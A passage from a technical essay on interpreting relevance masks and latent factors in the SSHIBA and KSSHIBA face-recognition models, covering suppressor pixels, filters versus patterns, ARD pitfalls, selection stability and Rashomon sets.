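The relevance λ_d multiplies the whole expression, so it limits how much the pixel can matter. But the sum can be near zero even when λ_d is high, and unlike λ_d, it depends on the label and the photograph.

### A used pixel with no information about the label

Suppose that B showed a large coefficient on a forehead pixel. That would establish use, but the pixel could still be unrelated to the person's identity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the standard example, in which two sensors record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

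x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor, a suppressor, measures none of the signal. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, the best estimate of s from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with an error variance of 0.5. Adding x₂ reduces the error to zero.

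In photographs, d could be the lighting. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists lighting among the possible suppressors in image classification, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) mentions background areas that record the lighting. A model could subtract the brightness of a wall from that of a forehead to get a better measure of skin tone. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, the wall might not be a pure suppressor, because photographs of one person from the same event may share their lighting.

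SSHIBA can represent the two-sensor example with s and d as its latent factors. With a noise variance of 0.25 in each pixel, the prediction coefficients are 0.69 and −0.55, and the sums of squared loadings are 2 and 1. Both pixels are light and the model uses both, but only the first is associated with the label. Removing the second pixel would still raise the error variance of the best prediction from 0.31 to 0.56.

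The size of a suppressor's weight can also be misleading. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues classify two conditions whose averages differ only in the first of two channels. The second channel is useless on its own (its correlation with the condition is 0.04 in their data). But its noise is correlated with the noise in the first channel, and the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between the output and the condition from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

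*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) explains that weights can cancel a disturbance only if they are perpendicular to the direction in which it moves the features. When that direction rotates, the weights rotate with it. In the paper's two-feature example, changing the signal's direction alters only the sign and length of the weight vector, so the disturbance largely determines which features get large weights. The paper's tests on VGG16, an image-recognition network, suggest that this also holds in much of a deep network.

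A weight's size also depends on the pixel's units. If x₂ were 10d instead of d, its best weight would shrink from −1 to −0.1, although the pixel's role would be unchanged. A displayed row of B should therefore show each coefficient multiplied by its pixel's standard deviation.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal from the data a filter, and the weights that describe how the signal appears in the data a pattern. Filters belong to backward models, which compute the quantity of interest from the measurements, and patterns belong to forward models, which describe how the measurements arise. In the two-sensor example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears at full strength in the first sensor and not at all in the second.

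For a single output, we can convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the features and dividing by the variance of the output. The two sensors have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so the first entry of the pattern is 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1 and the second is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. The output is s, which has a variance of 1, so the division changes nothing. Each entry of the pattern measures how strongly that feature varies together with the output.

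SSHIBA is a forward model, so the columns of W are already patterns, one for each latent factor. A bright pixel can be read as one where the factors are strongly expressed. But the mask adds up all the factors, including those that represent disturbances or are unrelated to the label. A pattern for a label must also include the label's loadings. Under the model's assumptions, the covariance between pixel d and a label score is Σ_k w_dk v_k, where v_k is the label's loading on factor k. In matrix form this is WVᵀ, and multiplying Bᵀ by the model's covariance matrix of the pixels gives the same result.

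Four pixels from the examples above show that a model may or may not use a light pixel, whether or not that pixel is associated with the label. The noise variance is 0.25 throughout.

| Pixel (plus noise) | Label | Sum of squared loadings | Prediction coefficient | Covariance with the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z₁, next to 3z₂ | z₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3z₂, next to z₁ | z₁ | 9 | 0 | 0 |
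| 0.8z₁ + z₂, next to z₁ + z₂ | z₁ | 1.64 | 0 | 0.8 |
| d, next to s + d | s | 1 | −0.55 | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues simulated how far filters and patterns diverge in larger problems. They generated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regressions to classify the data. The filters' correlations with the true signal pattern were only 0.44 without a penalty on the weights, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with one that favours small weights. All three put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Converting the filters to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

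Sparsity in the filter didn't remove the suppressors, because a sparse model may still need them to predict well. Haufe and colleagues suggest imposing sparsity on the patterns instead. SSHIBA does this by placing its ARD prior on the loadings of a forward model. The prior can switch off pixels where no factor is present, but it can't distinguish a factor that carries the label from one that carries the lighting.

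A pattern is only as good as the estimate of the signal behind it. If some of the disturbance remains in the output, the pixels that record it also light up in the pattern. A pattern also doesn't show which pixels the model uses. For example, the pixel with a covariance of 0.8 has a coefficient of 0.

### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor?

The same difficulty affects most of the popular methods for explaining predictions. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived mathematically what a range of methods would return for a problem with a known suppressor. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is y plus noise, the second is only noise, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best classifier is linear. If its weight on the first feature is 1, its weight on the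 second is −c s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noises. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in one of their illustrations, the second weight is −1.01.

| Method | What it computes | Credit to the suppressor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit change in a feature | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline input and the actual one | Yes |
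| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted around one input | Yes |
| Pixel flipping, permutation importance | Rise in error after removing or shuffling a feature | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of a feature, ignoring its correlation with the others | Yes |
| SHAP | Average change in the expected output as a feature becomes known | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that flips the prediction | Yes |
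| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Relevance passed back through a network, layer by layer | Yes |
| Linear pattern | Covariance between a feature and the output | No |
| Marginal plot | Average output among inputs that share a feature value | No |
| FIRM | Spread of the averages in the marginal plot | No |
| PatternAttribution | Weight multiplied by pattern | No |

Another method divides the variance that a regression explains among the features. It gives the suppressor a share of zero if it uses the same fitted model for every calculation, but a non-zero share if it fits a new model for each subset of features.

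Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of statistics from the training data, including correlations between features. That can't be the whole explanation, because one version of SHAP also uses these correlations and still assigns importance to the suppressor. The methods that return zero also all relate the suppressor to the output without holding the other feature fixed.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a medical example to show how holding one feature fixed can change the relevance assigned to another. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and both the meal and the disease raise the glucose reading. Eating breakfast is not associated with having diabetes. Among patients with the same reading, however, a large meal makes diabetes less likely because the meal explains the high glucose. In their equations, a patient with a reading of 140 after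 an average carbohydrate intake of 60 has about a 93% probability of diabetes. With the same reading after an intake of 110, the probability is about 0.5%. An explanation that conditions on glucose therefore gives breakfast negative relevance, which a careless reader might take to mean that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

SSHIBA's mask would fail this test too, because it highlights the suppressor. It also highlights pixels like 3z₂, which the model doesn't use and which aren't associated with the label. The gradient for that pixel would be zero.

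These derivations cover only a linear model with two features, one of which is a suppressor with no association with the label. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to carry some information about the target, and they concede that it is then unclear how much importance a method should assign them. The study shows that most of these methods can credit a feature that has no association with the label, but it doesn't estimate how often the highlighted parts of a photograph are suppressors.

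### What should an explanation mark?

Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, mainly because people may otherwise misread explanations. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a marker for it differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may then wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

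*Explainable AI needs formalization* questions what it means for a model to use a feature. If a model subtracts a disturbance perfectly, its output is independent of the disturbance, so it is odd to say that the model bases its decision on the disturbance. In the two-sensor example, raising x₂ by 1 in an image editor lowers the score by 1, but turning up the lamp raises d, and with it both x₁ and x₂, and leaves the score unchanged. Which of these counts as changing the pixel depends on what the reader wants to know. This matters for protected attributes such as race or gender, because a large weight on such an attribute may mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from other features.

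The opposing view is that an explanation should report whatever affects the model's output. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the attributions for an applicant's loan decision as measures of how influential each feature was. Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, divide a prediction among the features by averaging each one's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. One version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which for a linear model gives each feature its coefficient times its deviation from the average. Another version fills in values that are likely given the known features.

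Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and tested both versions on two problems. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by the version that ignores correlations, because the other version also gave credit to features that barely affected the model. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a sparse linear model, the version that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 genes. The model used some genes from correlated groups and left out others, and this version spread the credit back over the groups.

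Being "true to the data" in this sense reduces the credit a suppressor gets but does not remove it, so it does not satisfy those who require an important feature to be associated with the label. In a photograph with s = 0 and d = 1, both sensors read 1 and the score is 0. If s and d are normally distributed, the version that ignores correlations assigns 1 to the first sensor and −1 to the second, which is the suppressor. The version that accounts for correlations assigns 0.25 and −0.25.

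The association requirement also has a weakness, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. (With the 0 and 1 coding printed in their paper, each feature alone would be informative.) A rule that admits only features individually associated with the label would exclude both. This case can't arise in SSHIBA, whose scores sum separate contributions from the pixels, but it could in KSSHIBA.

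Martin and Haufe propose to keep the other features in view but to set them by intervention instead of conditioning on their observed values. In the diabetes example, breakfast then gets no credit. The method requires a causal diagram, which is hard to supply for the pixels of a photograph. If one took SSHIBA's own equations as the diagram, no pixel would cause another or affect the label, so setting the other pixels would change nothing. The result would reduce to each pixel's association with the label on its own. (Martin and Haufe assume that there are no hidden common causes, so applying their definition to latent factors goes beyond what they prove.)

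The dispute is still open. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance without access to the model, describes the choice between model and data as a well-known tension. For SSHIBA, each position requires a different picture, and both can be computed from the loadings learned in training. The differences between the rows of B show whether darkening the forehead in a photograph would change the predicted name, while WVᵀ shows whether foreheads distinguish these seven people.

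## Does a dark pixel mean that it does not matter?

Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues trained KSSHIBA to name people in four collections of photographs and displayed the four masks. They conclude that eyes and mouths are generally irrelevant to the task, and that the model relies mainly on hair, cheeks and face shape. In warpAR10P and Olivetti, they also find the area around the glasses relevant. They say this is because many photographs in those collections show glasses, and a person who wears them in one photograph wears them in the others.

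The claim that eyes and mouths don't matter needs more evidence than the claim that hair does. One accurate model that uses only hair shows that hair is enough to tell these people apart, but mouths could still be useful, because another model might do just as well with them.

It is also hard to see how the glasses area could be relevant and the eyes irrelevant, since glasses cover the eyes and an Olivetti image is only 32 pixels wide. In warpAR10P, the mouth is less dark than elsewhere. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues attribute this to the many photographs in which a cloth covers the face below the nose. If the same people also appear without the cloth, a light mouth area may reflect the cloth rather than the person.

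LFW also has far more data, with an average of 182 photographs per person, compared with 13 in warpAR10P, 11 in Yale and 10 in Olivetti. For warpAR10P, KSSHIBA has to set 2,400 pixel weights from 130 photographs. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues say that the LFW mask is sharper mainly because that collection is larger. If they are right, some areas of the other masks may be dark because the model had too little data to find anything there.

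### Two copies of one pixel

Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, and a linear model predicts a score from w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Only the sum of the two weights affects the prediction, so the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) are equally accurate. The lasso, a common method for sparse regression, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in all three cases, so they tie. ARD in a linear predictor has the same tie, because if the weights have prior variances v₁ and v₂, the probability of the labels depends only on v₁ + v₂.

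A sparse predictor can therefore drop either copy at no cost, and details of the algorithm determine which one goes dark. Anceschi, Dunson and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Joint Additive Factor Models for Multiview Learning*, make this criticism of methods that aim only at prediction. Any one of a set of highly correlated features is enough for such a method, so its selections tend to be unstable. (If each copy has some noise of its own, averaging the two improves the estimate, and there is a reason to keep both.)

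SSHIBA behaves differently because it has to reconstruct both copies. Each copy has its own row of loadings, and both rows come from the same regression on the same data, so they have the same loadings and the same γ. To switch one copy off, the model would have to treat all of that copy's variation as noise. With a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, this would lower the log probability of the data by about 2 per photograph, or 2,000 for a thousand photographs. Both copies therefore stay light, so redundancy with a neighbour is not enough to make a pixel dark in a SSHIBA mask.

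KSSHIBA is also a generative model, but its pixel weights sit inside the kernel. For two identical pixels, the exponent contains

λ₁(x − x′)² + λ₂(x − x′)² = (λ₁ + λ₂)(x − x′)²

Again, only the sum of the two weights matters. Both have the same gradient, so each training step changes them equally and any initial difference between them remains. One copy can therefore be darker than the other just because of its starting value. Pixels in a photograph are rarely exact copies, but neighbouring pixels on a cheek are nearly identical, and matching points on the left and right of a face may be too.

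### Low contrast and high contrast

A pixel can also be dark because its brightness varies little. In the following example, one latent factor z, with variance 1, generates two pixels that differ only in scale.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the model generates it | 10z + noise | z + noise |
| Noise variance | 25 | 0.25 |
| Squared loading | 100 | 1 |
| Squared loading divided by noise variance | 4 | 4 |
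| Squared loading after standardising | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two pixels are equally informative about z, and so about any label that depends on z, but B would have a hundredth of A's relevance in a SSHIBA mask.

The model would also make poor use of B, because SSHIBA has a single noise variance for all pixels. Suppose this settles at the average of the two true values, about 12.6. The model then treats B as almost pure noise, and its estimate of z has an error variance of 0.206. With the correct noise variances, pixel A alone would give 0.200, and both pixels together would give 0.111. B is dark and the model hardly uses it, although it could almost halve the error variance. In a face, a shaded eye socket might be such a region.

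Standardising the pixels, or dividing each by its standard deviation, solves the problem in this example. Both pixels then have a squared loading of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.2, so they are equally light, and the error variance falls to 0.111. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues present SSHIBA's learned average levels as a way to avoid normalising the data by hand, but these levels leave the pixels' spreads unequal.

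Standardising every pixel has the drawback of amplifying those that contain little except noise, such as pixels in a plain background. Once scaled, a pixel of pure noise has a noise variance of 1. If most other pixels are at about 0.2, the shared noise level doesn't fit the noisy pixel, and SSHIBA can improve the fit by giving that pixel its own latent factor, which would make it light.

Giving each feature its own noise variance avoids this. Anceschi and colleagues do so in their factor models, which they used to predict the onset of labour from immune, metabolic and protein measurements. With separate variances, the two-pixel model would reach an error variance of 0.111 without standardising. The squared loadings would still differ by a factor of 100, so a fair mask would have to divide each squared loading by its pixel's noise variance.

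Contrast has the opposite effect in KSSHIBA. A pixel with a standard deviation of 30 needs only a ninth of the λ of a pixel with a standard deviation of 10 to have the same average effect on the exponent. Eyes and mouths open, close and move, so their pixels may well vary more than those of a cheek. That alone could make eyes and mouths darker in the KSSHIBA masks. Multiplying each λ by its pixel's variance before displaying the mask would remove this effect.

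### Why kernels underrate straight lines

Even with equal contrast, a kernel's relevance values can be misleading. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, demonstrated this with eight inputs that were equally relevant by construction. The output was a sum of eight functions, one per input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3:

f_j(x_j) = A_j sin(φ_j x_j)

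The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, and the frequencies φ_j ran in equal steps from π/10 to π. Piironen and Vehtari chose the amplitudes A_j so that each function had a variance of 1. The first function is almost a straight line from −1.72 to 1.72, and the eighth completes a full wave. They fitted a Gaussian process to 300 data points and averaged the results over 200 simulated datasets. ARD gave inputs with nearly linear effects far lower relevance scores than inputs with strongly curved effects. But when they removed one input at a time and fitted the reduced model to the full model's predictions, each removal worsened the predictions by about the same amount on average.

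Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, repeated the experiment and found ARD values close to zero for half of the eight inputs. They proposed two alternatives based on the predictions instead of the kernel. One moves an input slightly and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. The other measures how much the average prediction varies as the input ranges over its plausible values. Both still rated inputs with curved functions higher when the inputs were uniformly distributed, though less so than ARD did, and both rated all eight almost equally when the inputs were normally distributed. Adding 42 irrelevant inputs gave similar results.

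The reason is that a kernel weight controls how quickly the function can bend. Take two training photographs that differ only at one pixel, with brightness 1 and −1 there, and suppose that their similarities enter the score with coefficients b and −b. For a new photograph with brightness x at that pixel, and no other differences, the score is

b(e^(−λ(x − 1)²) − e^(−λ(x + 1)²))

With λ = 0.01 and b = 25, the score is 0.49 at x = 0.5 and 0.98 at x = 1, so it rises almost linearly with a slope of about 1. The pixel therefore has a large effect despite its tiny relevance. A full wave between −1 and 1 would need a much larger λ, because a kernel this wide barely curves over that range.

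KSSHIBA fits λ to a reconstruction of the similarities rather than to the labels, so these experiments don't measure the size of the bias in its masks. But its scores are also linear in the similarities, so a low λ doesn't rule out a strong effect. For mouths, the first check would be the slope of the name scores with respect to the mouth pixels.

### Where does "dark" begin?

The same formula shows that very different relevances can lead to almost the same predictions. With λ = 0.0025 and b = 100, the score at x = 1 is 0.995 instead of 0.98, although λ is only a quarter as large. Cai describes this as a general weakness of ARD in Gaussian processes. For a common family of kernels, even ever more data within a fixed range determines only certain combinations, such as the ratio of the function's variance to its lengthscale, and neither quantity on its own. Two runs can therefore make the same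 predictions with visibly different lengthscales. Cai also says that the ranking of the inputs is often more stable than the values, and advises against reading much into small differences.

Ranking pixels by relevance still doesn't set a cutoff below which they are irrelevant. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues mention that a threshold on λ would let KSSHIBA select features, but they don't give one for the faces. Cai reviews several rules for choosing a cutoff. A fixed cutoff is arbitrary and depends on the scale of the problem, and cutting at the largest gap between relevances works only if there is a clear gap. A better option is to add an artificial input that is irrelevant by construction and keep only the real inputs whose relevance clearly exceeds that of the artificial one.

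One could shuffle a pixel's values among the photographs and add the result as an extra pixel. It would have the same contrast as the original but no connection to the other pixels or to the names. Adding several such pixels would show how light an irrelevant pixel can become in the mask by chance. In SSHIBA, this baseline would test only whether a pixel helps represent the photographs, because a pixel that records the lighting would exceed it without helping to name anyone.

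Weak effects are the hardest to separate from noise. Cai fitted Gaussian processes to 150 observations with three relevant inputs of different strengths and a growing number of irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest were still easy to distinguish from the irrelevant inputs, but the weakest was nearly indistinguishable from them. KSSHIBA's face collections have 1,024 or 2,400 inputs, so a pixel with a small but real effect could easily be among the dark ones.

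### Would another run leave the same pixels dark?

A mask comes from one training run on one sample of photographs, and a different run or sample could have produced a different mask. *Feature Selection* (2016), a review, reports that many well-known selection methods change their choices after small changes to the training data, and that methods which don't use labels are more sensitive to noise. *A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024) ran six methods seven times each on colorectal cancer data. One was so unstable when it selected few features that a single run gave no reliable information about the most relevant risk factors.

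Paananen and colleagues measured this for ARD by ranking the inputs on 50 random training sets from each of four regression datasets. On the Boston housing data, ARD put three different variables first almost equally often, while each of their two alternative methods put the same variable first in most of the training sets.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of stability in use and showed that none had all five properties they considered essential. Among other things, a measure should reach its maximum only if all the selected sets are identical, and its expected value under random selection should be constant. They proposed a new measure that has all five. To apply it, one draws M bootstrap samples (random samples of the same size as the original, with repetition), selects features on each, and computes

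stability = 1 − (average of s_f² over all features) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d))

Here d is the number of features and k is the average number selected per run. s_f² is the sample variance of feature f's values, which are 1 in the runs that select it and 0 in the others. The highest possible score is 1, and random selection scores 0 on average, as *FSDEM* (2024) explains. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) adopted this measure for data on microbial communities because it was the only one with all five properties.

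The correction for chance matters for masks because people tend to keep a large share of the pixels. Two random halves of a 2,400-pixel image share 600 of their 1,200 pixels on average. If the lighter halves of two masks share 900 pixels, the overlap is 75%, but the stability is only (900 − 600)/(1,200 − 600) = 0.5.

Duplicate pixels lower the stability score even when every run selects the same information. Suppose four runs each select two of four pixels. All four select pixel 1, two also select pixel 2, and the other two select an exact copy of pixel 2. The selection variances of the four pixels are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so the stability is 1 − (1/6)/(1/4) = 1/3. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem.

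Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, applies a selection method to many random subsamples of the data and keeps the features that the method chooses in, say, at least 70% of them. This removes features that were selected by chance, but it can also remove both members of a pair of duplicates, since the method may choose each in only half of the subsamples. For images, it would be safer to count how often the method selects any pixel from a small patch.

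Neither face study reports how stable its masks are. Comparing the masks from each model's ten starting points would have shown how much the starting point matters. Measuring the effect of the sample requires new training runs on resampled photographs. In LFW, resampling whole events would be better than resampling single photographs, because photographs from the same event are not independent.

### Equally accurate models that use different pixels

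Even a perfectly stable mask would describe only one kind of solution. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) study the set of all models in a given class whose expected error exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount ε. They call it a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

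A model's reliance on a feature is its expected error after the feature's value is replaced with the value from another randomly chosen example, divided by its expected error before the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement doesn't change the expected error, and 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within the Rashomon set.

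Duplicate pixels show how wide this range can be. Suppose two pixels both equal x, which has variance 1, and the target is x plus noise with variance 0.25. Each model below predicts the target with a weighted sum of the two pixels.

| Weights on pixels 1 and 2 | Squared error | Reliance on pixel 1 | Reliance on both pixels together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 9 |
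| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 9 | 9 |

All three models are equally accurate, but switching pixel 1 leaves the error of one unchanged and increases that of another ninefold. Switching both pixels together gives the same reliance for every model. Fisher and colleagues' definition allows for such groups of features, so one could measure reliance on the whole mouth instead of single pixels.

To conclude that the mouth doesn't matter for telling these people apart, we would need the highest reliance in the range to be close to 1. A lowest reliance of 1 shows only that some accurate model does without the mouth. Fisher and colleagues used this kind of reasoning on COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the model, so they computed how much kernel models that predicted the score about equally well could rely on race and sex. They concluded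 that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the kernel models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did.

Such ranges are also uncertain. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable too, and so combined the analysis of many good models with resampling of the data. The face studies didn't look for alternative models. A simple start would be to train a model on only the mouth region of the LFW photographs. If it identified the seven people accurately, the dark mouths in the KSSHIBA mask would reflect KSSHIBA's reliance on other pixels rather than a lack of identifying information in mouths.

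## What can a latent image say about a label?

In the SSHIBA paper, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues interpret the latent images as well as the masks. For the model used to identify seven people, they tentatively associate the first latent face with George W. Bush and the second with Hugo Chavez. For the attribute model, they find that latent faces tend to emphasize regions associated with attributes, such as the eyes or the forehead.

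Both readings infer which label a latent image relates to from how the image looks. But the image shows only a factor's pixel loadings. The loadings that link that factor to the labels are in V, and the paper doesn't show them.

### From a likeness to a label loading

We should expect a factor that resembles Bush even in a model trained without names, because Labeled Faces in the Wild has 530 photographs of him and only 71 of Chavez. If a factor is high for one person and low for everyone else, the pixel variance it explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that person's share of the photographs. In the naming task, p(1 − p) is about 0.24 for Bush and 0.05 for Chavez. If the two men's faces differed equally from the rest, a Bush factor would be almost five times as useful for reconstructing pixels. A Chavez factor in second place is harder to explain by his share of the photographs,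 so the names may have helped to produce it. It could also represent a broader trait, such as a wide face, that reminds a viewer of him.

The label loadings would help to decide. The score for label l is a sum over the factors,

ŷ_l = c_l + Σ_k v_lk ẑ_k

where ẑ_k is the model's estimate of factor k for the photograph and v_lk is the label's loading on that factor. Each product v_lk ẑ_k is the factor's contribution to the score. Together with the constant, the contributions add up to the same score that the prediction coefficients give, but they divide it among factors instead of pixels.

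Suppose a naming model has three factors, and both constants are zero.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loading for Bush | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | |
| Loading for Chavez | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Estimated factor value | 2 | −1 | 3 | |
| Contribution to Bush's score | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Contribution to Chavez's score | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

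The model scores Bush higher by 1.8, and 1.6 of this comes from factor 2. Factor 3 contributes the most to each score but has no effect on the choice between them, because it raises both equally. Even if everyone recognised factor 1's latent image as Bush, the factor would still account for only 0.2 of the difference. As with the prediction coefficients, the choice between two names depends on the difference between the two people's loadings.

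These contributions belong to one photograph. Across a collection, the factors have a variance of about 1, so a label loading of 0.2 moves the score by about 0.2 in a typical photograph. (The estimated factors vary somewhat less, because the prior pulls them towards zero.)

The attribute model can't have a separate latent face for every attribute. In an experiment with the same 73 attributes, SSHIBA started with 200 factors and kept 39, or 35 when Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues added the names as a third view. Many attributes must therefore share factors. A latent face that is bright around the eyes could contribute to the scores for glasses, eye colour, age and several other attributes at once, or to none of them.

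It would also help to show how each factor changes the average face, because a latent image is a pattern that the model adds to or subtracts from that face, not a face itself. Researchers who build statistical models of faces often show the average face next to two versions with the factor set to +2 and −2. A viewer can then see what changes, which may be the head's angle or the lighting rather than the person. The leading dimensions of such models commonly mix pose, expression and identity.

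### What does a factor precision of 0.3 mean?

Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues order the latent faces by α, the precision of each factor in the pixel view. They report that the faces become blurrier and less informative at an α of about 0.3, and suggest that pruning of factors could start around there.

Because α is a precision, a high value holds a factor's loadings near zero. If the faces are ordered from most to least relevant, α must increase along the sequence, and the candidates for pruning are the factors with α above 0.3. Mistaking α for a relevance score and deleting the factors below 0.3 would remove the strongest ones. If the values printed beside the faces decreased from the strongest factor to the weakest, they would have to be something other than precisions, such as the variances 1/α.

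When the gamma priors are vague, the update for α sets 1/α_k to the average of γ_d E[w_dk²] over all pixels, so an α of 0.3 corresponds to an average of 3.3. If every γ were 1, a typical loading would be about 1.8. But the overall scale of γ is nearly arbitrary. If every γ were ten times larger, a cutoff of 0.03 would select the same faces. So 0.3 may not mark the same strength in the naming model and the attribute model, although Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues report it for both.

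An average over all pixels also favours factors that cover the whole face. With every γ again at 1, suppose a lighting factor has a loading of 2 on all 2,400 pixels, and a moustache factor has a loading of 10 on 24 pixels and 0 elsewhere. The average squared loading is 4 for lighting and 1 for the moustache, so their precisions are 0.25 and 1. A cutoff at 0.3 would keep the lighting factor and delete the moustache factor, even if the moustache were the best way to recognise one of the seven people.

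The labels have their own factor precisions. Ordering the latent faces by these would be a better guide to which factors matter for the task, but it wouldn't show which names or attributes a factor affects, because each factor has one precision for all seven names or all 73 attributes.

### Which factors do pixels and labels share?

With a precision for each factor in each view, there are four possible outcomes.

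| Precision in the pixel view | Precision in the label view | Kind of factor | Effect on predictions from pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Shared | Can change the label score |
| Low | High | Pixels only | Almost none |
| High | Low | Labels only | Almost none |
| High | High | Prunable | None |

The pixels carry almost no information about the value of a labels-only factor, so the model's estimate of it for a new photograph stays near the prior mean of zero and the factor has little effect. It can still help describe how labels occur together, for example when two attributes tend to appear in the same photographs for reasons that aren't visible in the pixels.

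In the KSSHIBA paper, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues show this sorting on the Oil dataset, which has 2,000 samples, 12 measurements per sample and three classes. They gave the model 15 factors, one for each measurement and one for each class. Factors 0, 2 and 8 were strongly relevant to both views, factors 5 and 14 were relevant to only one, and factor 7 was relevant to neither and therefore unnecessary. When they plotted the samples by their values on factors 0, 2 and 8, the three classes separated easily.

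The comparison model was manifold relevance determination (MRD), a non-linear latent variable model built on Gaussian processes. MRD treated all its factors as shared, and most samples fell at a single point in a plot of its three most relevant factors. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 99.4% for KSSHIBA and 99.0% for MRD, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either set of factors as a description of the data, though KSSHIBA's factors are easier to inspect.

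In a larger example, *Multi-task longitudinal forecasting with missing values on Alzheimer's Disease* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Imani and colleagues, 2022) applies SSHIBA to records from 1,730 people. It divides the data into 14 views, most of them for different points in time, and predicts three outputs: the diagnosis, the volume of the brain's ventricles (its fluid-filled cavities), and ADAS13, a score from 13 cognitive tasks that rises as the disease progresses. The model learned 25 factors.

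| Number of factors | Outputs they are linked to |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Diagnosis, ventricle volume and ADAS13 |
| 5 | Diagnosis and ADAS13 |
| 5 | ADAS13 only |
| 10 | None |

Ten of the 25 factors describe only the inputs and play no part in any of the three predictions. If the inputs had been photographs, the latent images for these factors would have shown real patterns in the data, and nobody could have picked out those ten images from the other 15 by looking.

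Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues also conclude that ventricle volume is the simplest output to predict, because it needs only five factors, while the diagnosis needs ten and ADAS13 needs fifteen. Whether factor counts can support that conclusion depends on how freely the model can choose the factors.

### Eyes and mouth, or their sum and difference

A factor model can usually exchange its factors for different ones without changing anything observable. Take a model with one factor for the eyes, e, and one for the mouth, m. An eye pixel has a loading of 2 on e, a mouth pixel has a loading of 2 on m, and the label "smiling" has a loading of 1 on m. Now replace the two factors by their normalised sum and difference:

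s = (e + m)/√2

d = (e − m)/√2

If e and m are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so are s and d. The new factors therefore fit the model's prior as well as the old ones. The loadings change in the same way.

| | Eyes | Mouth | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye pixel | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
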